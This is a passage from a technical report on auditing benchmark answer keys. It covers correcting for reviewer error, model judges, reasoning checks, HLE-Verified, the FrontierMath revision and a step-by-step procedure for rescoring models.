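The reviewers accept some correct answers and some incorrect ones, so r = s_H θ + α_H (1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

θ = (r − α_H) / (s_H − α_H).

If reviewers accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and they accept 85% of a model's answers overall, the model's true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 88%.

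The same algebra applies when reviewers judge keys, and it matters most when wrong keys are rare. Suppose reviewers check 300 keys and reject 15, or 5%. If they reject 90% of wrong keys but also 3% of right ones, the true share of wrong keys is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%. That is about seven keys, so more than half of the 15 rejections are the reviewers' mistakes, though the formula doesn't identify which ones.

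Someone also has to measure s_H and α_H, using other items whose answers are already settled. Checking more of the disputed items doesn't reduce the uncertainty in those two numbers. If the reviewers can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, s_H is close to α_H, and dividing by s_H − α_H magnifies the sampling error. With s_H = 0.8 and α_H = 0.3, the division doubles the standard error.

The formula also assumes that reviewers are as reliable on the disputed items as on the items used to measure their reliability. The disputed items are probably harder, in which case the correction will be too small. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, a single verdict on each item can't determine the true rate.

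### Another model as judge

A judge from outside the panel adds one more vote, and a high accuracy score can overstate the value of that vote. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%.

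Researchers can correct for a judge's errors only after measuring them with human labels. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy from Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of answers directly. Even under ideal conditions, only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model reduced the number of labels needed, and none did on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. Choi and colleagues treated the official keys as correct, so a judge that rightly accepted an answer the key rejects was marked wrong. These figures may therefore understate how good some of the judges are.

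Models are more useful for finding possible faults than for deciding whether they are real. Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to audit 168 benchmarks. On command-line tasks, it found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers had fixed. The researchers considered these fixes the strongest test of the agent because the maintainers had not seen its findings. They also checked 11 of its findings on other tasks by hand and confirmed 8.

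A model can also produce stronger evidence than its own verdict. For example, it can write a short program that lists every case, or find the textbook page an item came from. A person can then run the program or read the page instead of relying on the model's judgment. By contrast, the labels GPT-5.4 assigned to Land and Bikel's items rest on the model's judgment wherever no person checked them.

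### What written reasoning can show

Most models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer can treat this text as a proposed proof. If it interprets the question correctly and every step is valid, the answer is right, even if the model reached it another way.

Two different valid derivations that lead to the same answer give extra protection against a slip the reviewer missed. For the hawk question, one model might solve the integral exactly and another might add up the lengths of short straight lines. An algebra mistake in the first would not affect the second. Both answers would still be wrong if both models misread the equation of the curve. This argument rests on logic, not on an experimental result.

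If every model's reasoning makes the same unstated assumption, the panel's answers are in effect one derivation repeated. Liu's synchrocyclotron problem is a 2026 example. The assumption suggests a shared error but doesn't prove one, because it may be standard in the field. The reviewer has to compare it with the item's wording.

The official solution deserves the same scrutiny. One item in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many page reads and writes it takes to combine two database tables without storing intermediate results. The item's official solution used the smaller, filtered tables, as if the database had stored them. Zhai and colleagues applied the no-storage condition and changed the answer key to 465.

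A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. GPT-4o's two replies to the hawk question in JudgeBench, for example, don't show where their wrong numbers came from. This limits what a reviewer can infer from how similar several models' reasoning is. Four models may write the same standard explanation after reaching the answer in different ways, or write different explanations for an answer they had all memorized.

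A flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer wrong either. Among the mathematics items that failed HLE-Verified's first check, reviewers judged 59.6% of the official answers valid and 65.9% of the official explanations invalid. These percentages add up to more than 125%, so at least a quarter of the items had a valid answer with an invalid explanation. The benchmark supplied those explanations, but a model under test can also make a mistake in a step that doesn't affect its answer.

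### Rewording the item or changing its numbers

A reviewer can also test why the models disagree with the key by changing the item and asking the models again. The uses described here are arguments for how such a test should work, and no experiment on disputed keys supports them.

Rewording the question helps when the dispute may come from an ambiguity. The reviewer could write two versions of the carriage question, one in which the price doubles every hour and one in which each later hour costs $30. If the models answer $105 to the first and $75 to the second, they can do the arithmetic, and the dispute is about what the original wording means. For the synchrocyclotron problem, the reviewer could state exactly when the protons cross the gap. If the models then give the official answer, the reviewer still has to check whether the original problem contained that information.

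The key to the Colombian consumer-protection question was "both", but every model chose something else. The reviewer could ask the models about each authority separately. If they answer that both authorities are competent, they probably stopped at the first true option. If they answer that one is not, the dispute is about the law, and someone needs to consult the statute.

Changing the numbers helps show whether a model calculated its answer or remembered it. Suppose the hawk flies at 45 metres and the prey falls along y = 45 − x²/45. The prey lands at x = 45, and its path is 22.5 × (√5 + ½ ln(2 + √5)), or 66.6 metres, long. Models that had only memorised 209.1 from SciBench would probably fail this version.

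Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a wrong method can give the right answer for some numbers. In the lens question, subtracting the refractive indices gives the correct focal length of 10 inches in air, just as dividing them does. Both methods also correctly predict that the lens stops focusing in a liquid with the same index as the glass. A reviewer who tried only these two cases would miss the error. The rival methods must give different answers for the new numbers, and the reviewer must know the right answer from other evidence, or the test only adds another opinion.

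When Zhai and colleagues corrected faulty question statements, every model they tested became more confident in its answers on average, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points out of 100. Confidence hardly changed across the whole benchmark. So if a model becomes more confident after a reviewer adds a missing detail, the original question may have been incomplete. But these figures are averages over many items, and a confident model can still be wrong.

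### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues applied several of these kinds of evidence to all 2,500 items in Humanity's Last Exam. In the first stage, outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the explanation. Several models also tried each item, with eight attempts, and internal experts weighed the results. The reviewers accepted an item only if they had positive grounds to think that the question and answer were sound. They accepted 668 items unchanged.

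In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired items that looked fixable, without changing what each item was meant to test. Internal experts then chose one repair or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain, and each has a label with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 668 figure doesn't mean that the other 1,832 items had wrong keys. For most models, the gain on the full test was about a quarter of the gain on items whose question or answer changed. If the full test contained the same items before and after revision, about a quarter of them had such a change.

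Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 percentage points. Their results for individual models, on the items without images, run from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Model | Full test, before | Full test, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
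| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

After the repairs, every model scored higher on the repaired items than on the full test. One harmless explanation is that benchmarks that select for difficulty tend to keep easy questions with wrong answer keys, as MMLU-Pro's filter did, and these questions are easier than the rest once the keys are corrected.

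The repairs could also have changed some keys to match errors that the models share. Zhai and colleagues state that agreement among models doesn't prove an answer correct and that experts made the final decisions. But in the second stage they instructed one model to propose a repair after reading earlier models' responses, and another to choose among the candidates, so the experts could see proposals influenced by the models' answers. Higher scores therefore can't confirm that the new keys are right. A better test would be for new experts to solve a random sample of the revised items without seeing the old or new keys.

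The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the test. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points, less than the average of 9.0, so the results don't suggest that the repairs favoured it.

### The FrontierMath revision

FrontierMath shows how many errors expert review can miss. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and other mathematicians reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an estimate, made at release, that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI also reported that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

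On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid but held back new scores pending a thorough human review.

Epoch AI released the corrected version on June 12, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. In the most difficult tier, it removed 7 of the 50 problems and corrected another 12. The 42% may be higher than the share flagged in May because it includes less serious errors. Neither notice gives the number of flags that the human reviewers rejected, so the revision can't show how accurate the AI-assisted review was.

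The earlier estimates and the 42% figure may not count the same kinds of error, but differing definitions alone can't easily explain such a large gap. Reviewers of very hard problems probably overlook many mistakes, and an error rate estimated at release can be several times too low.

Two smaller corrections from January 2026, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, show how the type of fault affects rescoring. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the saved answers. The other had a faulty question, so the saved answers could not be used. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Weaker models were not rerun, so the new scores would miss any that could have solved it.

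### Why reviewers must also check matching answers

Many audits start from the items where a model's answer didn't match the key, as the Yale team's audit did for four of its six benchmarks. This finds correct answers that were marked wrong but misses wrong answers that were marked correct, so the corrected score is too high.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the bias. A test has 1,000 items, and 40 of them have wrong keys. Two models each get 880 of the other 960 right. On the 40 with wrong keys, model A gives the true answer 30 times and the key's false answer 10 times. Model B, which may have learned the wrong keys, does the reverse.

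| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on items with sound keys | 880 | 880 |
| True answers on items with wrong keys | 30 | 10 |
| False answers that match a wrong key | 10 | 30 |
| Official score | 890 | 910 |
| Score after checking only the misses | 920 | 920 |
| True score | 910 | 890 |

For model A, the official score is 20 points too low and the one-sided correction is 10 points too high. The official scores rank the two models in the wrong order, and the correction hides the difference between them because it credits both with all 40 items.

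Choi and colleagues' method for setting limits on a model's accuracy also shows the problem. Reviewers who check only model A's 110 misses learn that 30 of those answers are right and 80 are wrong, but nothing about the other 890 answers. Without further assumptions, the true score could be anything from 30 to 920, and the one-sided correction gives the highest value in that range.

Comparing models reduces the bias. If model B disputes the ten wrong keys that model A matched, reviewers will find all 40 wrong keys, and applying the corrections to both models gives the true scores. But if every model matches a wrong key, no dispute will reveal it.

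The remedy is to check a random sample of the matching answers as well. In the example, 10 of model A's 890 matching answers are false. A sample of 100 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them, so finding no false answers would be weak evidence that there are none. With a sample of 300, that chance is below 2%, and scaling up the number found to all 890 answers gives an estimate that averages 10, with a standard error of about 4.

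Reviewers can sample some groups of items more heavily, such as subjects with many copying errors, as long as they choose items at random within each group and weight the results by the group's size. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and simulated estimating its accuracy from 200 human labels. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when every group got the same number of labels.

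### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Remove grader errors first.** Save every model's full answer, and compare it with the key by meaning or numerical value. This keeps answers such as "1, 2, and 4" off the experts' list.
2. **Choose the items to check.** Take every item on which the panel agrees against the key, or a random sample if there are too many. Add a random sample of items on which the models match the key. Mix the two groups so that reviewers can't tell which is which.
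3. **Look for evidence that needs no vote.** Trace each item to its earliest source, and compare the wording, the options and the answer. Calculate the answer wherever possible, and have a second person repeat the calculation.
4. **Ask two experts to answer independently.** Show them the item without the key or the models' answers. Record what they decide before they talk to each other.
5. **Show them the rest.** Give the experts the key, its explanation and the models' reasoning, without indicating which answer is official. Record any change of mind and the reason for it. Reword the item or change its numbers if the dispute seems to depend on an assumption.
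6. **Assign a label.** Use "key upheld", "wrong key", "other defect" or "unresolved". An item is unresolved if the experts still disagree after discussion, or if the answer depends on a source or a specialist that nobody has consulted. Note what would settle it. GPQA Diamond's item 106 belongs here until an expert checks it.
7. **Rescore every model.** Apply corrected keys to the saved answers. If the wording has changed, run the item again on all the models, including the weak ones.
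8. **Report the uncertainty.** Give each score twice, counting the unresolved items first as right and then as wrong. With 15 unresolved items in 1,000, the two scores differ by 1.5 percentage points. Use the random sample to estimate how many wrong keys remain, with a correction for the reviewers' error rates if anyone has measured them.
9. **Publish the changes.** Give the corrected benchmark a new version number, list the evidence for each change, and tell the maintainers of any benchmark that copied the items.
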